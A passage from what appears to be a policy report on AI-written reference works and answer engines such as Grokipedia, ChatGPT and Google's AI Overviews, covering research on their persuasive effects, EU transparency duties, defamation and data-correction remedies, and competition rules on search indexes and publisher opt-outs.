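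Wikipedia also influences where tourists stay. Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues (*Wikipedia Matters*, 2023) added text and photographs to randomly chosen articles about Spanish cities in several foreign-language editions. Overnight stays by visitors from countries where those languages are spoken rose by about 9% in the tourist season, mostly because of additions to articles that had been very short. Booking a hotel costs money, so this is stronger evidence of influence than a questionnaire answer.

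All three field experiments added useful material where Wikipedia had little or none, and they show that adding text to a trusted encyclopedia changes behaviour. None of them slanted an existing article. It is less certain that slanted text would have as much effect, because some readers would notice the slant or find a better source. A High Court judge, for instance, can read the original decision, but a tourist choosing between two unfamiliar towns has less reason to check.

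They also tested Wikipedia, which had built up its readership and reputation over many years. The same text on Grokipedia would reach far fewer people, and some of them would trust it less. An answer engine with a billion users comes closer to Wikipedia's reach, and AI Overviews, which also draw readers away from Wikipedia, may come closer still.

### Persuasion by chatbots

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Conversations with two leading models changed people's opinions 41% and 52% more than a written message of about 200 words from the same model. An encyclopedia entry is more like the written message, so the chatbot results probably overstate how much an article can persuade, although the written messages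 also changed opinions.

The other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about ten points. Both studies used chatbots to try to persuade people who had agreed to talk to them. Someone who looks up a date of birth doesn't expect an argument and may be less on guard, but also spends much less time on the text.

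### What nobody has measured

A July 2026 review by Vlahos and colleagues found that research on Grokipedia had mainly compared its text with Wikipedia's. Those comparisons don't measure whether reading the articles changes what people believe. Researchers could test this by comparing people who read Grokipedia's articles, people who read Wikipedia's, and people who read neither. Without the third group, they couldn't tell which article had changed people's minds.

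Researchers would have to choose the articles carefully. Grokipedia and Wikipedia have similar articles on most subjects, so a study using a random sample might find no difference between the groups even if a few hundred contested articles had a strong effect. Using only the most notorious articles would overstate the overall effect.

There is a little evidence on how long these effects last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants again a month after the conversations, between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion remained. The effect of glancing at a search summary might fade faster. But people who use the same answer engine every day could see the same slant many times, and no experiment has followed ordinary users long enough to show whether repetition sustains the effect or whether users learn to discount the slant.

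Effects on a whole population are even harder to measure, and the position paper by He and colleagues has no figures for how much society amplifies AI's influence. Suppose one adult in ten reads a slanted summary about fluoride and changes their opinion by 0.4 points, as in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. The average opinion would shift by 0.04 points, too little for an ordinary poll of a thousand people to detect, though perhaps enough to decide a close local vote. People also talk to each other, which could spread the effect or correct it.

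The effect on public belief depends largely on whether readers use sources with different slants. Slants in different directions partly cancel out across the public. If one answer engine leans the same way for everyone, its effects don't cancel out, so a small effect on each reader could add up.

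## What can owners be made to disclose and correct?

Two European Union laws already require AI companies to disclose some information about the text they publish. The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on very large online services, while the AI Act covers AI systems and models of almost any size. Most of these duties do not apply to Grokipedia, and none would have required it to tell the public that its editing had stopped. People who are the subject of a false entry have separate remedies, mainly defamation law and, in Europe, the right to have personal data corrected.

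### The Digital Services Act, step by step

The heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, according to *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can then designate a service as very large, and the company then has four months to comply.

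The company's first task is a risk assessment under Article 34, which requires it to identify the systemic risks, meaning potential harms to society, that come from its service and any related systems. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article, available in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, includes among the risks illegal content, harm to elections, and harm to fundamental rights, such as the freedom and pluralism of the media. It does not list factual accuracy separately. A search engine therefore has to consider whether its summaries are drawing readers away from newspapers, but it could reasonably leave out factual errors such as wrong dates for medieval kings.

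The company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it found. It chooses the measures itself, and an independent auditor checks its compliance every year. The Commission and the national regulator can demand internal data. Another law firm, Burges Salmon, explains in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* that fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

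Article 40 opens some of this data to researchers by two routes, which Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Researchers vetted by a regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks or the company's measures against them. Others, including researchers at nonprofits, have a right only to data that is already public on the service. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the rules protect confidential information and trade secrets, so even vetted researchers won't see everything.

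Enforcement has been slow. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications for internal data by the end of 2025, and that six were withdrawn. The Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million in May 2026, two years after designating it. It has also fined X €120 million, partly for failings in its public archive of advertisements, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems. So Grok, Musk's chatbot, already faces some scrutiny when it runs inside X, though his encyclopedia doesn't.

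### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first generative AI service in that class. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, compared with 119 million for Microsoft's Bing and 364 million for Google Search. The companies supplied these figures, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing how they were counted. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties for very large search engines, according to the press release, reposted as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. In early December 2026, only the general duties for search engines applied to ChatGPT.

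ChatGPT's status had been in doubt because the Act predates it. The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT's search function easily meets the format requirement, since a written answer is a format. The word "intermediary" fits less well, because an intermediary normally passes on other people's material and ChatGPT writes its own text. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and decided that its ability to search the web was enough to meet the definition.

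The 159.1 million are users of the search function, and it isn't settled whether the duties also cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. Southern's finding that most answers to logged-out free users in the United States involved no search suggests this could matter a lot. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which is a precedent for applying the duties to only part of a product. But they think plain chat may count as one of the "related systems" that Article 34 covers. Their argument seems strong in practice, because the same model writes both kinds of answer, and an auditor could hardly assess one without learning about the other.

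Even if a service is designated, its owner may not have to assess the decisions that matter most for reference text. Before the August change that sharply cut ChatGPT's citations of Reddit, Article 34 would have required an assessment only if the change was likely to have a critical impact on a listed risk. OpenAI could plausibly have called it routine tuning. Slaughter and May expect risk assessment to be harder for AI services in general, because the services change quickly and companies have little guidance.

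### Getting data about AI Overviews

Google Search has been under these duties since 2023, and its AI Overviews show that a company can satisfy the regulator without informing the public. According to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*, the Commission confirmed that Google had submitted a special risk assessment before launching the summaries in the EU. But AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, still couldn't tell whether or how Google had assessed the summaries.

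AlgorithmWatch requested internal data in October 2025, in the first week that vetted researchers could do so. It asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google to read the AI Overview, according to its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*. The request went to the German regulator, which had to check that it met the requirements. The access rules had arrived 20 months late. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was using the access route for vetted researchers in its investigation.

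In September 2025 the group easily got AI Overviews about the German government, including several that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. It later noticed that Overviews on politics had become rarer, which nobody explained. In the meantime, AlgorithmWatch and an alliance of media organisations had complained, and Press Gazette reports that they asked the Commission to open proceedings against Google. Google may have made the change in response to the complaint or for other reasons.

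The data AlgorithmWatch wants would be good evidence about newspapers' lost readers, but it wouldn't show whether the summaries are accurate or slanted. To check that, researchers would need a large sample of questions, with the answers people received and the pages Google retrieved for each question.

### Labels on AI-written text

The AI Act's labelling rule applies to much smaller publishers. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use AI to write text and publish it to inform people on matters of public interest have had to label it as AI-generated. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, health, consumer safety, and scientific or cultural developments that people might debate. An AI-written biography of a senator clearly needs a label, but an article on a chess opening probably doesn't.

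The rule has an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which a person or company takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and has to examine the substance, including the facts. A spelling check or a review by another AI system isn't enough. The publisher loses the exception if AI makes substantive changes after the human review. The publisher also has to make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

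Grokipedia doesn't appear to qualify, since Grok writes the articles and decides on the edits. Its notice "fact-checked by Grok" may not be an adequate label either, because readers could assume that a person wrote the article and an AI only checked it. But the duty doesn't cover text published before 2 August. Grokipedia was frozen on that date, so none of its articles needed a label until updates resumed in September, and articles that Grok hasn't updated since then still don't need one.

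Answer engines mostly escape this rule. The guidelines treat text as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, and their example of text outside the rule is a chatbot's news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. A false sentence that would need a label on a web page would therefore need none in a private chat, even if the chatbot repeated it in a million of them. Other parts of the Act do apply to chatbots. Their makers must ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in the text. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to add the marks. All of these transparency duties now apply, although the EU postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027.

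Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National regulators handle most enforcement. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the EU's AI Office is responsible in some cases, such as when one company provides both the model and the system built on it.

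Labeling a page as AI-written helps readers decide how far to trust it, but the label doesn't show who instructed the model, what the instructions were or when anyone last checked the facts.

### The summary of training data

The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data, using an official form. The AI Office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) shows how little a company may choose to reveal. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, collected up to June 2026. In the field for the most relevant domain names, xAI lists only types of site, such as "legal/government resources" and "community sites". xAI also states that it trains the model partly on text written by Grok, but not whether that text includes Grokipedia.

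Other big developers are no more forthcoming. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a way to grade the summaries for transparency and usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* currently gives Grok 4.5 a C for both, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The lab has found 80 summaries and believes another 46 are missing. When enforcement began, no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, according to the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

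Apertus, a public-interest model from Switzerland, gets an A and an A+, so a fuller summary is possible. Commercial developers have more reason to disclose less, since a list of websites could help competitors and invite copyright claims. Even a perfect summary would not cover changes to an encyclopedia's instructions or the sources it retrieves.

### Would these duties have revealed the halt?

Grokipedia is far too small to be subject to the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties. Even if each of its estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026 had come from a different person in the EU, it would have reached only 15% of the user threshold for those duties.

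Grokipedia might not fall under those duties even if it grew. The Act defines a platform as a service that lets users spread their own material to the public, and a search engine as one that searches the web. Grokipedia mainly publishes text that its owner's model wrote, so the company could argue that it is neither. Regulators could counter that readers submit edit requests on the site. Wikipedia is on the Commission's list of very large platforms because volunteers write it, although it keeps far better public records than Grokipedia does.

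If the Commission had designated Grokipedia anyway, the yearly risk assessment and audit could have come many months after the editing stopped. The advance assessment applies to new features, and switching off an old one probably doesn't count. Vetted researchers could have requested the internal edit records, but they would first have needed a reason to suspect a problem. DiResta and Robertson probably got their answer faster from the public pages and the Wayback Machine.

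The AI Act would have helped even less, because the label and training summary it requires can be accurate even when nobody is updating the encyclopedia.

| Duty | In force in December 2026? | Does it apply to Grokipedia? | Would it have revealed the halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, audit and data access | Yes for 25 services; from January 2027 for ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox | No | Possibly, but late |
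| Label on AI-written text | Yes | Only to text published since 2 August 2026 | No |
| Machine-readable marks | Yes | Probably, through Grok | No |
| Summary of training data | Yes | To Grok, the model behind it | No |

### A duty designed for reference works

DiResta and Robertson suggest a useful test for AI-written reference works: whether outsiders can observe the system's behaviour over time, and whether its record is stable enough to hold it accountable. Four requirements would do much to help these works pass it.

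The most important disclosure is a complete edit log that anyone can download. Each entry would give the time, the old and new wording, who or what proposed the change, the decision and the reason for it. If the software later lost track of a passage, as it did in March, it would add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged. The publisher could also make tampering evident by attaching a short code, called a hash, to each entry. Software would compute each hash from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry would change its hash and all the later ones, so anyone who had saved the latest hash could tell that the log had been altered.

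Hashes can't reveal a change that the owner never logged. The owner would also have to release regular copies of all the articles, preferably through an independent library, so that outsiders could compare the text with the log.

The second requirement is public notice of mass rewrites and long pauses. A regulator might require notice when 1% of articles are rewritten in a day or when seven days pass without a decision. Under the seven-day limit, notice of Grokipedia's halt would have been due on 1 May, three months before DiResta and Robertson published their audit.

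Third, the owner would publish the model's standing instructions, its rules for choosing sources, and every change to either. Fourth, each article would show when its text last changed and when the system last checked it against its sources. This is the cheapest requirement for the owner to meet. A reader who saw "last checked 24 April" in August would have understood the problem without a specialist's help.

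Answer engines would need a different kind of disclosure, because they have no standing articles. Their owners could publish the share of citations that goes to each major website, and give notice when a change to retrieval shifts those shares sharply. They could also give researchers a random sample of questions and answers, with personal details removed. Marchal and colleagues call for technical systems that track where AI-generated information comes from, and these records would be a modest start.

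### Cost, gaming and secrecy

Storage would cost very little. At five kilobytes each, the 225,496 suggested edits in DiResta and Robertson's sample would take up about one gigabyte, which fits on a phone. A full copy of six million articles, at 40 kilobytes each, would take up about 240 gigabytes before compression. Wikipedia, which is funded by donations, already publishes downloadable copies of its articles and their histories. Staff time to handle complaints and check the records would cost more, and could burden a university department or a hobbyist.

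The duty should therefore depend on a work's reach. Answer engines also spread an encyclopedia's text, so a regulator could count its articles and how often large answer engines cite them, as well as its visits. A small work could then meet the basic requirements with a dated page and a simple log, which free wiki software produces automatically.

Owners would look for ways around the rules. They could split a mass rewrite into batches just below the limit, refresh the "last checked" date without checking anything, or publish bland instructions and train the slant into the model. Auditors could catch some of this by adding up changes over a month, or by running the published instructions on the same model to see whether the resulting articles lean the same way as the published ones. Slant from training would be much harder to prove.

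Outsiders could game the system too. If content farms know exactly which signals lead Grok to rely on a page, they will imitate those signals. That is a good reason to keep some spam filters private, or to show them only to vetted researchers. The case for hiding the general source rules is weaker, since Wikipedia has published its own ratings of sources for years.

Companies may also claim that their instructions are trade secrets. This would be harder for xAI to argue, because it published Grok's chatbot instructions in 2025 after the "white genocide" incident and kept operating. A log of changes to public articles would reveal even less of commercial value. Companies have a more plausible case for keeping the sources of licensed or private data secret, but they could describe those sources to an auditor in confidence.

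American law is a bigger obstacle. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that those reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce them. Courts could also block a requirement to explain an encyclopedia's editorial rules. A requirement to publish dates and past versions might be easier to defend because it covers facts rather than the owner's views, but the owner would still have a serious argument that the state was interfering with a publisher.

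### Suing over a false entry

Defamation law offers a remedy for a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation, but many errors in reference works don't qualify. Adair would have no case over the award from Manhattan College, because it flatters him, and nobody can sue for defamation over a slanted account of an idea.

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, one of the first American decisions on a chatbot's statements. A ChatGPT response to a journalist had included the claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon established that this was false and never published it. The court found that ChatGPT came with warnings that it could be wrong, and that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the claim as fact. It also found that Walters hadn't shown that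 OpenAI was at fault and had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

An encyclopedia's owner would have more trouble with the first of these grounds. Grokipedia's fact-checking notice encourages readers to trust its articles. A plaintiff could also save a copy of the page and show a court exactly what an employer or customer had seen.

Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public figures in the United States must also prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This is difficult if no person read the article before it went online. A letter to the company's lawyers would make it easier, because the company would then know about the complaint. A correction submitted through Grokipedia's form might not have the same effect, since perhaps only Grok would read it.

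The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. The case ended without a ruling, so it set no precedent for people with less money or publicity. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google the same year over a claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Unlike Walters, Wolf River said it had lost customers, and it sought more than $100 million.

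A German court was quicker to hold an AI company responsible. Grok had posted on X that Campact, a campaigning organisation, received taxpayers' money. Campact denied this, and in September 2025 the Hamburg regional court issued an interim injunction against xAI. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement because it had appeared on Grok's account. The same reasoning would suit an encyclopedia well, since its owner publishes the articles on its own site under its own brand. But the order was provisional and covered a single claim.

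### Does American platform immunity cover AI text?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects online services from liability for information that others provide. This is why the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, can publish the work of strangers. In 2008 a New Jersey court dismissed a literary agent's claims against the foundation under Section 230 because volunteers had written the disputed text, though the agent could still have sued the volunteers.

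The protection doesn't cover a service that is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. This seems to describe Grokipedia, whose owner's model writes the sentences. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content isn't protected when it goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's material. The law's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI. But Gorsuch's remark isn't binding, and the court decided that case without ruling on Section 230.

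The argument for immunity is that a language model only rearranges what others have written. *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a case about Google's search results, gives it some support. An automated extract had placed a man's name right after words about indecency with a child, which came from a different case. In 2016 a federal appeals court found Google immune because other people had written the words and Google had only shortened them. An AI summary that quotes a web page accurately looks similar, but one that invents an embezzlement charge doesn't, because no other person supplied the charge.

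Grokipedia's owner could have a stronger claim to immunity for passages copied word for word from Wikipedia than for passages Grok rewrote. Wording that a reader proposed and Grok accepted unchanged would fall in between. The edit log would matter in court because it would show who supplied a false sentence.

### Correcting personal data in Europe

EU data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without proving harm to their reputation. The organisation normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, the person can complain to a data protection authority for free or go to court. This could help with mundane errors that defamation law doesn't cover, such as a wrong birthplace or the career of someone else with the same name.

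Language models have proved hard to correct. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained about OpenAI on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain information about him. A year later noyb took up the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The story included his real home town and the correct number of children. ChatGPT stopped repeating it after OpenAI connected it to web search, although noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model.

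An encyclopedia's owner has less excuse for leaving an error in place, because the owner can correct the page without retraining the model. The owner would then have to stop Grok from putting the error back in the next rewrite. It might be enough to attach a note to the article and require Grok to read it before each revision.

The right covers only living people and matters of fact, so a politician can't use it to get a kinder description of their record. EU countries must also make exceptions for journalism and for academic and literary expression, and an AI-written encyclopedia might claim one of them. Without such exceptions, powerful people could use data protection law to clean up their biographies, on Wikipedia as well as on Grokipedia.

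In a 2022 case about Google's search results, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google has to remove a link to a page if the person complaining shows that a significant part of the page's information is manifestly inaccurate. They don't need to win a lawsuit against the page's author first, but they do need to provide the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and Google doesn't have to investigate for them. If the court applied the same standard to encyclopedias, Adair's baseball career would be easy to disprove, but a misleading summary of a long controversy would probably stay.

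Correcting a page also doesn't correct the copies of it. The law requires an organisation to tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but the owner of a public website seldom knows which programs have copied it. If owners published their corrections in a public feed that software could read, answer engines could replace the old version on the same day.

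## What can competition law do?

Competition law restrains companies that have market power, whatever they publish. It hardly applies to Grokipedia, which has a small audience and much larger rivals. It matters far more for Google, which writes AI answers and also controls the search index behind them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest in writing rules for this, while the EU and the United States have cases under way. Nearly all these measures protect publishers or rival companies. Readers may benefit indirectly, but some of the rules could worsen the answers they get.

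### The search index as a bottleneck

A search index is a stored and sorted copy of the web. A program called a crawler visits pages and copies their text, and the search engine records what each page covers so that it can find the right ones in a fraction of a second. Answer engines need an index for retrieval. A company without an index must build or rent one, or do without current facts.

Very few companies have built an index of the whole web. Building one takes enormous storage and constant crawling, and many websites block unfamiliar crawlers but admit Google's because they depend on Google for visitors. Google's main crawler did about half of all web crawling in May 2025, according to an industry estimate in the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google also uses clicks to learn which results people find useful. The judge in the US government's search case found that Google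 received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined.

Even OpenAI has struggled to do without other companies' indexes. It asked for access to Google's search results in 2024, and Google refused. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI was still years away from its goal of answering 80% of queries with its own search technology. Smaller companies have fewer options, because Microsoft stopped selling raw results from its Bing index to most outside developers in August 2025.

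Google has power over publishers too, because its crawler collects text for both ordinary search results and AI Overviews. According to testimony in the US case, reported by the Columbia Journalism Review, Google could use a publisher's articles in AI Overviews even if the publisher had opted out of AI training. A newspaper could keep its articles out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search or giving up the extracts that appear under its links. Google could therefore use the newspaper's text to answer questions and also decide how many people saw the newspaper.

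Publishers have good reason to worry about AI-generated search answers. The share of news searches ending without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched, according to Similarweb figures also reported in the Columbia Journalism Review. Other changes could explain part of that rise, but a randomised field experiment described by Search Engine Journal gives stronger evidence. When researchers removed AI Overviews from some searches, clicks on ordinary results rose by 38% and users were just as satisfied.

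### Britain's rules for Google

On 10 October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search. A company qualifies if it has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, and a position of strategic significance there. The status lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct without first proving an abuse, as long as each rule is proportionate. It doesn't mean that Google broke the law.

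The CMA imposed its first such rule on 3 June 2026, to protect publishers. It defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rule covers newspapers, universities, Wikipedia and even Grokipedia. It has four main parts:

- Google must let publishers withhold their text from AI Overviews, AI Mode and its AI products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant. The opt-out covers training, fine-tuning and grounding, which means using retrieved pages to write or check an answer.
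- Google may not push publishers down the ordinary search results, or display them differently there, because they opted out.
- Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately in AI search answers, and give readers a clear way to reach them.
- Google must explain how it uses publishers' text, and tell publishers how often their pages appear in AI search features and how many people click on them.

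The opt-out has gaps. Google doesn't have to remove text that is already in a model, and it can still use open datasets that contain copies of an opted-out article. The rule covers only answers shown to people in the UK, although it includes a safeguard against Google punishing a publisher in other countries for opting out in the UK.

Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block only the AI crawler. The CMA thought this would work about as well as the opt-out but cost much more. It also pointed out that regulators would still have to check what Google did with the text internally.

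On 17 June the CMA added a fair ranking rule. Google must rank unpaid results, including those in AI Overviews, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It must also give businesses advance notice of significant changes and deal with their complaints. If Google cut a site's citations as sharply as ChatGPT cut Reddit's in August 2026, it might have to warn British businesses first. OpenAI has no such duty because it doesn't have strategic market status. Musk's company could use the complaints process if it believed Google had demoted Grokipedia unfairly.

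The CMA has also proposed a screen where people would choose their search service. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* that people using Google's Chrome browser on computers and iPhones wouldn't be able to skip it. The consultation closed on 9 October, and the CMA was still analysing the responses on 5 November, according to Wraight (2026) in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*.

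### What Google has done so far

Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply with most of the publisher rule. It has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages, and until 17 December 2026 to comply with the fair ranking rule.

Google met part of the publisher rule early. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that on 31 August Google gave website owners worldwide a switch that takes their sites out of its AI search features. By 10 November, publishers could see how often their pages appeared in those features, but not how many clicks they got. Google hadn't said whether publishers outside the UK would ever receive the click data.

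Publishers also complain that the switch is all or nothing, so they can't leave AI Overviews but stay in AI Mode. The rule allows this. The CMA considered requiring a separate switch for each feature but decided this would add too much complexity.

Google's reports to the CMA should give better evidence of compliance. They are due every six months in the first year and must include data on how many publishers use each control. The CMA expects to make Google publish at least a summary.

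### The opt-out dilemma

Chris Dicker, whose company owns the product-testing site Trusted Reviews, told Digiday that "everyone is holding off" on using Google's AI opt-out. He said publishers won't switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it brings. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* calls the opt-out a "theoretical right" for similar reasons.

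The ban on ranking penalties may not protect publishers who opt out of AI features. It applies to search results outside those features, and Google has been putting Top Stories, its carousel of news links, inside AI Overviews. Southern (2026), in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot*, warns that a site that opts out could lose its place there even if its ordinary ranking stays the same.

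*'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google has also threatened to exclude from its trial payment deals any publishers who opt out. The CMA might object, because the legal power behind its rule covers incentives as well as outright demands to accept AI features. But Google could reasonably reply that no company pays for articles it isn't allowed to use.

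Even with better data, the main difficulty would remain that each publisher has to decide alone. Suppose ten newspapers report the same court ruling. If one opts out, Google can write much the same summary from the other nine, and the newspaper that opted out loses any visits its link would have brought. If all ten opt out, Google has to pay them or do without their reports. Staying in can therefore be the best choice for each newspaper even when they would all gain by opting out together.

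The CMA acknowledged publishers' worry that they can't afford to opt out. It still expects the rule to strengthen their bargaining position and says it may bring forward further measures on a "fair exchange of value" if needed.

### Cases in Europe and the United States

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google abused its dominance by using publishers' text in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying publishers fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. Unlike the CMA, the Commission has to prove an abuse, but it can then fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

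In the summer of 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out and what commercial factors would influence them (The News International (2026), *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*). If many publishers say that they can safely opt out, Google can more easily argue that it doesn't force anyone to take part. The British rule may therefore have helped Google's defence in Brussels. The investigation was still open in late October, when five French publisher groups added a complaint based on the launch of AI Overviews in France that July (Rijo (2026), *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

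Turkey has already gone further. According to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), an interim order of 8 October lets news sites leave Google's AI answers while staying in its search results, and entitles them to non-discriminatory terms that reflect the value of their content.

The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", the largest platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Under this law the European Commission ordered Google on 16 July 2026 to share search data and open Android, its phone software, to rival AI services, as reported in Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). A week later, in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), the Commission found that Google Search ranked the company's own services, such as flight and shopping comparison,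 more favourably than other companies', and fined Google €460 million.

That finding didn't cover AI Overviews. To include them, the Commission would probably have to show that an Overview is a distinct service and that Google favours it over competing services. Google can argue that an Overview is only another way of presenting search results.

ChatGPT could become a gatekeeper too, but the Commission hasn't designated it. The usual test requires a company to be worth at least €75 billion or have large European revenues. Its service must also have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. OpenAI easily meets the value threshold, and ChatGPT's search function, already designated under the Digital Services Act, has over three times the required monthly users. The Digital Markets Act's definition of a search engine also fits ChatGPT slightly better than the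 Digital Services Act's, because it refers to a "digital service" rather than an "intermediary service".

The main obstacle to designation is time. The law presumes that a service is entrenched only after it has met the user thresholds for three financial years, and ChatGPT's search function opened in October 2024. The Commission could designate it sooner after a market investigation. Designation would require OpenAI to share search data with rivals and offer publishers fair terms of access, but it wouldn't require ChatGPT's answers to be accurate.

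In the United States, a federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The remedies, announced in September 2025, give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some index data, including the web addresses of pages, when Google last crawled them and how likely they are to be spam. These competitors also get some data on what users searched for and clicked on, and can buy search results from Google for up to five years. They don't get the text of the pages, so a new company would still have to crawl the web itself.

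The judge refused to order an opt-out for publishers. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked him to postpone the data sharing until the appeal was over. The government, which had wanted stronger remedies, appealed in February.

Some publishers have sued Google themselves, including Chegg, which sells study help and homework answers, in February 2025 and Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, that September. Both argue that Google illegally requires them to supply text for AI answers to appear in search. A win for either could let American publishers appear in search without supplying that text, an option the judge in the government's case declined to order.

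### Bargaining together

Publishers might escape the opt-out dilemma if they could negotiate as a group. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li argue that journalists, researchers and other producers of information should be able to form coalitions and agree terms with AI companies. They expect that otherwise AI companies will take most of the value of the information, leaving too little money to produce more of it.

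A coalition of competitors that agrees on a price, and refuses to supply anyone who won't pay it, looks very much like a cartel. American antitrust law exempts employees who bargain through a union, but generally not independent businesses. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused to take new court-appointed cases until their fees rose, even though they were badly paid and represented poor defendants. Newspapers that jointly withdrew from AI Overviews to raise their fees would face a similar objection.

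Competition law leaves some room for cooperation. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that the licences through which composers jointly sell the right to play millions of songs were not automatically illegal, because no composer could offer such a licence alone. A joint licence to retrieve articles from thousands of small websites might be treated the same way for the same reason, especially if members could also make their own deals. Publishers can also agree on technical standards for AI companies with less legal risk than agreeing on prices.

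Legislators can create an exemption from competition law, as Australia did in 2021 when it let news publishers bargain jointly with large platforms. A similar American bill passed a Senate committee in 2022 and again in 2023 but didn't become law. In Britain, the CMA could require Google to offer fair payment terms, though it hasn't done so yet. If Google broke such a requirement, the CMA could eventually have each side make a final offer and choose one of the two offers.

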